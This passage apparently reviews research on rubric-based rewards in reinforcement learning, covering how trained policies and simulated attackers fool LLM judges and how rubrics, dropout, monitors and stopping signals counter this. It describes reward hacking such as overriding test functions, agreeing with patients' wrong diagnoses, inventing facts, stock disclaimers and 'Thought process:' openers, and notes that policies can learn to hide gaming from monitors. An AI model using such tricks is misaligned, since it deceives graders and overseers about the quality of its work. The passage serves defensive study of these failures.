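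Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested a judge for questions about images on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The bad ones lacked a final answer, were irrelevant, were plausible but wrong, or aimed to fool the judge. In the standard setup, the judge only extracts a value from the answer where possible, and a script compares it with the correct value. When the judge made the comparison itself, it was slightly more accurate on ordinary answers (95.3% against 95.0%) but accepted more of the answers that aimed to fool it (21.2% against 18.0%). A test on ordinary answers alone would therefore have favoured the setup that was easier to fool.

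Bad answers can also serve as training data for the judge. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 existing examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the combined set. It almost never accepted openers such as "Thought process:", although the training data contained none of the ten phrases in the test. On ordinary answers, it agreed with GPT-4o as closely as a similar judge trained without the fragments did.

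### Planting faults in good answers

A more robust judge still can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. In *Mubric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria by damaging good answers. They derived 201 kinds of damage, such as inventing a fact or breaking a step in an argument, from real pairs of better and worse answers. A model applies the suitable ones to a good answer, one at a time. If the score barely drops, another model revises the rubric. The revision stays only if it penalises the damaged answers more heavily.

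In one example, a user asks for a recipe for tahini, a sesame paste. The damaged recipe falsely claims that toasting removes all the natural oils from the seeds. It scored 100 out of 100 under the original rubric. After the revision added a criterion against false claims, the damaged recipe scored 87.5 and the good one still scored 100. Part of the drop came from a criterion about quantities, which the planted error did not affect, so the judge probably deducted that part by mistake.

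The damaged answers seem to be essential. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, acting as the judge, picked the better of two answers in 47.9% of cases with the original rubrics and 51.8% with the revised ones. When the same model revised the rubrics without seeing any damaged answers, accuracy fell to 45.4%. The Mubric researchers did not train a policy with their rubrics.

### How RubricArmor attacks and repairs a rubric

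RubricArmor, by a different team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, starts from the rubric and writes bad answers to fit it. The procedure has six steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question alone.
2. An attacker reads the rubric and writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. It also describes the failure.
3. The judge grades the answer, one criterion at a time. The attack counts only if the answer meets all of them.
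4. A second judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the failure is real and serious.
5. A repair agent makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this failure and similar ones.
6. The first judge grades the same answer again. The change stays if the answer now misses at least one criterion and a reviewer approves. The reviewer checks that the change really catches the failure and doesn't exclude other correct answers.

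The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change.

For example, an answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. All criteria have equal weight, so an answer that misses one loses about a fifth of the reward. A seriously flawed answer could therefore pass the test in step 6 with nearly 80% of the reward, and might still score higher than an honest answer that misses two criteria.

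The researchers tested which parts of the loop mattered by measuring how often the rubrics picked the better of two answers, averaged over nine test sets.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired rubrics | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible failures but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes an answer with no deliberate flaw, and nobody confirms a failure | 72.8% |
| Full method | 77.1% |

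On two of the nine sets, the version without written answers did worse than no repair (69.1% against 74.7%, and 88.2% against 89.9%). RubricArmor suggests that repairs based on unconfirmed failures can penalise good answers. This fits the Mubric result, where revision without damaged answers also lowered accuracy.

### Training with repaired rubrics

The RubricArmor team then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests, once with the original rubrics and once with the repaired ones. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a policy's answers beat a fixed model's, and their scores below are adjusted for length or style. HealthBench-Hard contains 1,000 difficult medical conversations.

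| Benchmark | Policy | Before training | Unrepaired rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 72.5 | 75.6 |
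| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

The repaired rubrics gave better results in every row. The medical gains are the most convincing, because doctors wrote those criteria and the researchers did not use them in training. On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, however, the smallest policy scored slightly lower with repaired rubrics (20.0) than with unrepaired ones (20.4), although the other two policies improved.

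These results are only indirect evidence about gaming. The researchers did not measure false credit during training, and the judge for every benchmark was GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policies had fooled. The runs also lasted fewer than 50 updates (three passes through 2,000 requests, 128 at a time), whereas the policies that Wang and colleagues rewarded for a planted feature took at least 68 steps to exploit it.

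### Rubrics for questions with no valid answer

RubricArmor relies on a model to decide, case by case, whether a flaw is serious. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the standard in advance. It collects 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to say that they don't support it. Each task comes with a certificate listing what an honest answer must say and must not claim.

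In one task, the user asks for a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents include no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. In the rubric Claude Sonnet wrote, one criterion gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials means no chance. Another gave 15 of the 100 points for avoiding any expression of uncertainty. By enforcing the user's unreasonable demand, the rubric penalized honesty. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

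Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as rubric writers. Each wrote a rubric from the question and the documents, with no hint that the task was impossible. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote the highest-scoring answer it could. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this attacking answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checked the attacking answer against the certificate. A rubric failed if the attacking answer violated the certificate but scored at least as high as the honest one.

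| Rubric writer | Failures, 150 tasks | Failures, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 11% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

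The researchers chose the hard tasks because at least two of three reference models had failed on them, so the rates in the last column are high by design. Failures also clustered in a few kinds of task. Rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 52% of tasks with too little evidence, 16% of those with conflicting sources, and none of those whose question had a false premise.

Adding a general instruction to make the rubric reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. Failures on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would easily explain.

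Detailed criteria did not necessarily make a rubric safer. For comparison, the researchers used one generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. It failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can help an attacker by showing exactly which unsupported claim will earn points.

The failure rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificate. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacking answers, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15 failures, Gemini 3.8 Flash 30 and GPT-5.6-sol 34. The other two models flagged all 15 that Opus flagged, but nobody has established which of the three is most accurate.

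Results for a single rubric are also weak evidence about the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks some rubrics failed and others held up. A developer therefore has to test the exact rubrics that the training run will use.

### Revising one criterion

In an invented example of such a test, a healthy 30-year-old who has had a cough and a mild fever for three days asks how to treat them at home. One criterion is "Advises seeing a doctor if symptoms worsen."

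The attacker writes, "Rest, drink plenty of fluids, and consult a healthcare professional if your symptoms worsen." This answer meets the criterion, and Shan and Shao note that stock disclaimers can do this. But the reader still doesn't know which symptoms to watch for, and might wait too long to get help after becoming short of breath.

The first revision reads: "Names at least two warning signs that mean the reader should see a doctor." This excludes the stock sentence, but it might also reject an honest answer that says "If you become short of breath, go to hospital at once", because that answer names only one sign, though arguably the most important one.

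The attacker now writes, "Get urgent care if you have shortness of breath, chest pain, a runny nose, a sore throat, a headache, tiredness, back pain or trouble sleeping." Two of these are real warning signs, so the answer passes. But almost everyone with a cold has several of the others, so the list doesn't help the reader decide when to go.

The second revision reads: "Tells the reader to get urgent care for shortness of breath, chest pain or coughing up blood (one is enough), and does not give the same advice for ordinary cold symptoms such as a runny nose or tiredness." With this wording, the indiscriminate list fails and the honest answer that names one sign passes again. The two parts belong in a single criterion because an answer with no warnings would pass the second part if it were scored separately.

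This version might reject an honest answer that adds "See your doctor if you are still tired after three weeks". A judge could mistake this advice to make a routine appointment for advice to seek urgent care.

| Answer | Original | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Indiscriminate list | Met | Met | Not met |
| Honest, names only shortness of breath | Met | Not met | Met |
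| Honest, names urgent signs and mentions lasting tiredness | Met | Met | Uncertain |

These are the verdicts a careful reader would expect, but the training judge may give different ones, so the developer should run it on all four answers after every revision. RubricArmor regrades only the latest attacking answer and relies on the reviewer's opinion of honest answers, so it could miss a mistake like the one in the first revision.

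An answer could still pass the second revision by listing 20 genuine emergency signs that have little to do with a cough, such as slurred speech or sudden loss of vision. A limit on the number of signs would stop that, but if the developer reused the rule for other questions, it might reject a careful answer to a patient with several illnesses.

### What a simulated attacker can miss

RubricArmor's attacker is told to write "a plausible, complete response" and not to submit a plan or instructions to the grader. So it should never try "Thought process:" or an outline that only describes an answer, although policies have learned both tricks in training. Zhao and colleagues discovered the "Thought process:" trick only because a training run collapsed. A developer can add known tricks to the test by hand, but that doesn't help with tricks nobody has seen.

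The search is also small. RubricArmor makes at most seven rounds of attacks on each rubric, while a training run can produce tens of thousands of responses. Ray similarly acknowledges that fuzzing with templates doesn't reproduce the full range of answers a trained policy writes.

A second attacker can find exploitable rubrics that the first misses. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each attack the same 45 rubrics. Opus exploited 16 and GPT-5.5 exploited 15, with 12 in common. Of the 19 rubrics that at least one of them exploited, Opus missed three and GPT-5.5 missed four. Some of this difference is probably chance, because repeating a test with the same models also changed some verdicts.

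A simulated attacker can also find gaps that a policy would rarely reach, since it reads the rubric and the policy usually doesn't. Qin and colleagues tested 18 of the hard tasks without an attacker. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each without seeing the rubric, and the judge used the rubric to pick the best. On 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the judge picked an honest one every time. On the other five, Sonnet wrote no honest answer, so the judge could not have picked one under any rubric.

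To decide which gaps to repair first, a developer can sample the starting policy and measure each pattern's exposure, as Lyu and colleagues did. But those samples show only how the policy behaves before training, and some exploits have appeared only after 400 or more training steps.

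## What can be changed while training runs?

During training, the policy's responses show which gaps it has found, and a developer can react to them. The simplest measure, changing which criteria count from one step to the next, requires no knowledge of the gaps.

### Dropping criteria at random

In ordinary rubric training, every criterion counts at every step. If the policy learns an easy way to satisfy one, such as opening each answer with a bulleted summary to meet "well-organized", it earns reward for the trick every time.

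*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. With 30 criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, 15 would count, and probably a different 15 the next time the same question came up. At least three criteria always remain. All 16 responses to a question are scored on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so grading takes the same amount of compute as before.

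The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the Qwen3 models' answers to questions outside the training set, taken from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which is too expensive for grading every training response.

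Without dropout, Sonnet's medical score for the 8B policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Sonnet's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The table shows Sonnet's average scores over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard, no dropout | 30% | 50% | ResearchQA, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
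| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The researchers recommend dropout rates of 30% to 50%. At 60%, which they tried only on the 8B medical policy, the score was half a point lower than without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters in an answer.

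The 3-point gain looks unreliable. It comes from the 4B medical policy at 50%, the only setting in which the researchers ran dropout twice, and the second run scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. Nearly all the other figures come from single runs, so medical gains of one or two points could be due to chance. The science gains are mostly larger, and they appear at every model size and both rates.

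Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With 50% dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53% by step 600. Without dropout, it peaked at 67.5% near step 200, so stopping there would have given a much better policy than training to step 600 with dropout.

### Why resampling might help

Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 4 points. One gets all 4 from a single criterion that the judge credits too easily, and the other gets 1 point from each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both responses keep a lead of 2 points on average. But the first loses its whole lead half the time, while the second does so only 1 time in 16.

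For a dropout rate *f*, the variance of a response's lead is

variance = *f*(1 − *f*) × the sum of the squared leads on each criterion

At 50%, that gives 0.25 × 16 = 4 for the first response and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the second. A loophole in one criterion therefore raises the reward less reliably than a broad improvement does, although its average share of the reward is unchanged. The researchers treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

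If the intuition is right, dropout should do little against a trick that works on many criteria at once. A claim of compliance that sways the judge on the whole rubric would raise the score whichever criteria remained.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout in a similar way. One rubric about nursemaid's elbow, an injury common in toddlers, requires the response to say that it is less common after age 5 and very rare after 7. Another criterion requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" with the same content. Dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so both disappear half the time.

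Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six tabulated comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain was again for the 4B medical policy, where an earlier pair of runs gave the opposite result (25.1 with blocks, 26.2 without). Grouping criteria by wording also misses some duplicates. In the elbow rubric, two criteria about the peak age of 2 to 3 years ended up in different blocks.

The researchers also tried the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which responses in a group differ most. The 8B medical policy averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% when they changed nothing. They suggest that the criteria with the most variation may be the ones the policy is learning to game. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one run with a slightly modified version of POW3R.

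### Writing new criteria from current answers

Dropout can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Somebody has to add criteria for such faults, and the policy's latest responses are a good place to look for them. A rubric writer working during training can read those responses, whereas RubricArmor's simulated attacker had to guess what a policy might do.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) finds new criteria by comparing answers. At each step, the current policy and a *control* model each write eight responses to a question. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain and join the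 original rubric for that update.

For example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks until the rubric has a new criterion that distinguishes them.

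The prompt tells o3-mini to base every criterion on one of the two responses and to focus on differences that "distinguish genuinely helpful responses from those gaming the system". It also calls for positive weights, so a new exclusion has to be worded like "Avoids unrelated chemical details".

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training:

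error in the update ≤ typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers this ceiling. But the argument depends on the judge marking every criterion correctly and on the new criteria belonging in the rubric. A lenient judge can give false credit on new criteria as easily as on old ones.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of human-written rubrics, one for everyday requests and one for expert science and mathematics questions. Adding criteria during training improved results by up to 8% compared with keeping the rubrics fixed. The test rubrics for these two datasets contained none of the added criteria, so the higher scores on them did not come simply from grading the model on rules written for it. The experiments measured general quality, not false credit.

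Rezaei and colleagues found that models identify new criteria more easily from a pair of responses than from a single one, and that the previous step's policy works about as well as the starting model as a control, if not better. The starting model may still be the safer choice for catching gaming, because once a habit such as self-praise is widespread, the previous step's policy has it too, and comparing against that policy won't reveal it.

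### Rubrics that gain and lose criteria

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) also add criteria during training and remove some. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long research reports with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write a rubric for most questions, and those criteria stay for the whole run.

At every step, GPT-4.1 then reads all the current responses to a question, including the material the policy found in its searches. It writes positive criteria for strengths missing from the rubric and negative ones for bad habits. For example, a policy might copy passages word for word from its sources because copied text matches its citations perfectly, and a negative criterion can penalise this.

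To keep the rubric short, the system drops any added criterion on which all responses score the same, since it has no effect under GRPO. It ranks the rest by how much their scores vary and keeps only the top few.

However, a ban may be dropped because it worked. Once no response copies its sources, all responses score the same on the criterion against copying, so it drops out. If the copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, avoid this by marking such criteria as dormant and reactivating them if the failure recurs, though they use the criteria to revise an agent's prompts and tools, not to train its model.

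Ranking by variation favours the same criteria as POW3R does, which may be another drawback. If the policy has just found a trick that works on one criterion, some responses will use it and others won't, so scores on that criterion will vary and it will rank near the top.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's scores on four benchmarks by 6.4 to 16.0 points, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on example reports. The reinforcement learning also rewarded correct formatting, searching and good citations, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of changing the rubrics alone.

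### A second judge that looks only for gaming

A developer can leave the rubric alone and have a separate judge enforce the exclusions. The Ant Group filter did this for two kinds of praise. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested a general version, which they call a monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings, each with a known loophole, and repeated every experiment ten times:

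- In *coding*, the policy earns 3.0 for passing a set of tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. It can cheat by writing its own function with the same name as the one that runs the tests.
- In *medical chat*, many patients suggest a wrong diagnosis. The policy earns 1.0 for agreeing with a doctor's answer but still gets 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient.
- In *biography writing*, the reward counts the number of facts twice as heavily as the share that are true, so inventing facts pays.

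The monitor's prompt has five parts. The first two are a general definition of reward hacking and a description of how the task is graded that doesn't reveal the loophole. The third is a list of ways to manipulate an evaluation, and the fourth is a scale from 0 (a genuine attempt) to 10 (pure manipulation) that describes several scores in between. The last part contains the question and response. The prompt also includes a rule against trusting the response's own explanations: "Focus on what the response actually does, not what it claims to do."

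The researchers chose a cut-off score for each monitor that would wrongly flag about 5% of honest responses. Models use the scale differently, so the cut-offs varied. In coding, the cut-off was 3 out of 10 for Qwen3-235B and 1 out of 10 for Kimi K2.5. A flagged response lost 3.0 points, the full reward for a correct solution.

With Qwen3-235B as the monitor, most coding runs still ended in cheating. The rewards help explain why. Cheating earns 3.5 points before any penalty. Wong and colleagues calculate that a monitor with 90% accuracy and purely random errors would cut this to an average of 0.8. An honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time when cheating takes off, would earn about 1.25 after wrong flags:

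- cheating: 3.5 − 0.90 × 3.0 = 0.80
- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.10 × 3.0 = 1.25

On a fixed test set, Qwen3-235B caught only 67% of cheating responses and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest ones. Even if the monitor did as well in training, by the same arithmetic cheating would earn a reward of about 1.48, roughly the same as the 1.45 for an honest attempt. Its detection rate may fall during training, because policies can learn to hide gaming from a monitor.

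Policies trained with a more capable monitor, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. The two monitors had almost the same accuracy on the fixed test set, so that test would not have shown which to choose.

### Lower cut-offs and better rewards

In medical chat, the Qwen3-235B monitor caught only 14% of the responses that wrongly agreed with the patient, because its cut-off was set to limit wrong flags. Wong and colleagues then lowered the cut-off, used a more capable monitor and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. Together, these changes reduced wrongful agreement by 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The policy's medical accuracy did not fall.

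The biography results show the limits of what a monitor can repair. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the detail score depends on the number of factual claims, true or false.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Flawed reward, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Flawed reward, first monitor | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Flawed reward, improved monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
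| Corrected reward, no monitor | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The first monitor had no effect, but the improved one stopped the model from inventing facts on a large scale. The researchers then undid the improvements one at a time and found that the lower cut-off and the more capable monitor were both essential. Correcting the reward so that it no longer counted detail twice produced more accurate biographies than any monitor did. If a developer knows which rule is at fault, fixing that rule is better than using a monitor to catch its effects.

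Easier problems also reduced cheating in coding, even without a monitor. Cheating took over in all ten runs on the hard set and in six of ten on the easy set. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that tricks gave an advantage only on hard mathematics problems.

### Penalise or discard?

A developer can subtract points from a flagged response or leave it out of the update. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a coding problem, of which one is a correct solution, one is a cheat and six are honest failures, and the monitor flags the cheat. The table shows the adjusted scores that GRPO would compute from the rewards above.

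| Treatment of the cheat | Correct solution | Cheat | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.62 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| Subtract 3.0 points | +2.47 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Discard | +2.27 | no effect | −0.38 |

The penalty makes cheating as unattractive as failing honestly, but no worse. Discarding the cheat means that training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Discarding a flagged response does less harm than penalizing it when the monitor is wrong. If all eight responses are honest failures and the monitor flags one, a penalty pushes that response far below the other seven. If the developer discards it, the remaining seven are equal and nothing changes.

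Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them makes it possible to use a much less precise monitor. Besides language models, Wong and colleagues tested *probes*, small classifiers that take the policy's internal activity as input instead of its text. Their best probe for medical chat flagged 75% of wrongful agreement on a test set, but also 48% of other responses. Because the researchers discarded the flagged responses, the policy lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, and wrongful agreement fell by 22 points. Discarding did not have this advantage in coding when the monitor was a language model.

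Larger penalties suppressed cheating better, but they can also make avoiding the penalty count for more in the reward than solving the problem. When the researchers made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score and doubled its weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

### When to stop

When the training judge is weak, its score can keep rising long after the answers have stopped improving. Checking with stronger judges would show when quality peaked, but it costs money at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that requires no judge, the *self-internalization gap*, which compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt.

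At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then compute how probable the policy finds those same responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it. They use log-probabilities, which are closer to zero for more probable text, and average them over the tokens of each response:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

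The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view. For example, the average might be −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it, a gap of −0.25. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.70, the gap shrinks to −0.10, which means the policy has moved closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it.

In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the reference panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Two measures that both rise for much of a run will correlate to some extent anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so someone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier.

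The measure also worked for larger policies trained on medical questions with the weak judge.

| Policy | Panel's score peaks at step | Gap closest to zero at step |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 250 | 250 |
| 14B | 200 | 200 |
| 32B | 400 | 325 |

A developer who chose the checkpoint by the gap would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for choosing by the training judge. The method works, but it made little difference in these runs. It would matter more in a run like the 8B science one in *Rubric Dropout*, where the score fell by more than 20 points.

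Mahmoud and colleagues checked two ways the gap could be misleading: it could shrink because the responses written with the rubric got worse, or just because responses got longer. The panel's scores for the responses written with the rubric stayed stable throughout training with the weak judge, which is evidence against the first explanation. The evidence against the second is that responses grew most in the runs with the weak judge, where the gap stopped shrinking partway through.

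The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's writing follows the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model's answers. But the gap kept shrinking until the last checkpoint, so a developer who relied on it would have continued training.

### An agent that reads the training logs

A person can often spot a new habit by reading enough responses from different stages of a run. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this automatically and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a planted bonus. The agent receives the step number, question, response, rubric and total score, but isn't told how much of the score came from the bonus.

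It starts by comparing early and late responses and guessing what has changed, for instance that many late responses praise themselves. It then writes code to count the suspected feature at different steps, narrows down when the feature became more common, and checks whether high-scoring responses contain it. If the evidence supports none of its guesses, it ends without an alert. Otherwise it reports the step where the change began and the evidence.

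The best version found the hacking in all six runs. In five of them, it misjudged the starting step by 4 to 16 steps. In the sixth, which involved the three-part format, it was 82 steps late, but that habit had spread so gradually that the researchers placed its start somewhere between steps 301 and 443. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six but usually dated them less accurately. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, even when one of them could see the scores. Praise or a warm closing looks harmless in a single response and looks suspicious only when it becomes more common during training.

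All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without it. Each run also had a single planted feature, which is easier to find than several habits developing at once. Because the agent compares early responses with late ones, it can detect hacking only after the hacking has continued for some time. A developer would therefore need saved checkpoints to return to.

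The agent's report could help a developer write an exclusion rule before restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but the agent doesn't repair anything itself. Wang and colleagues suggest using the detected patterns to improve the reward, but they have not yet tested this.
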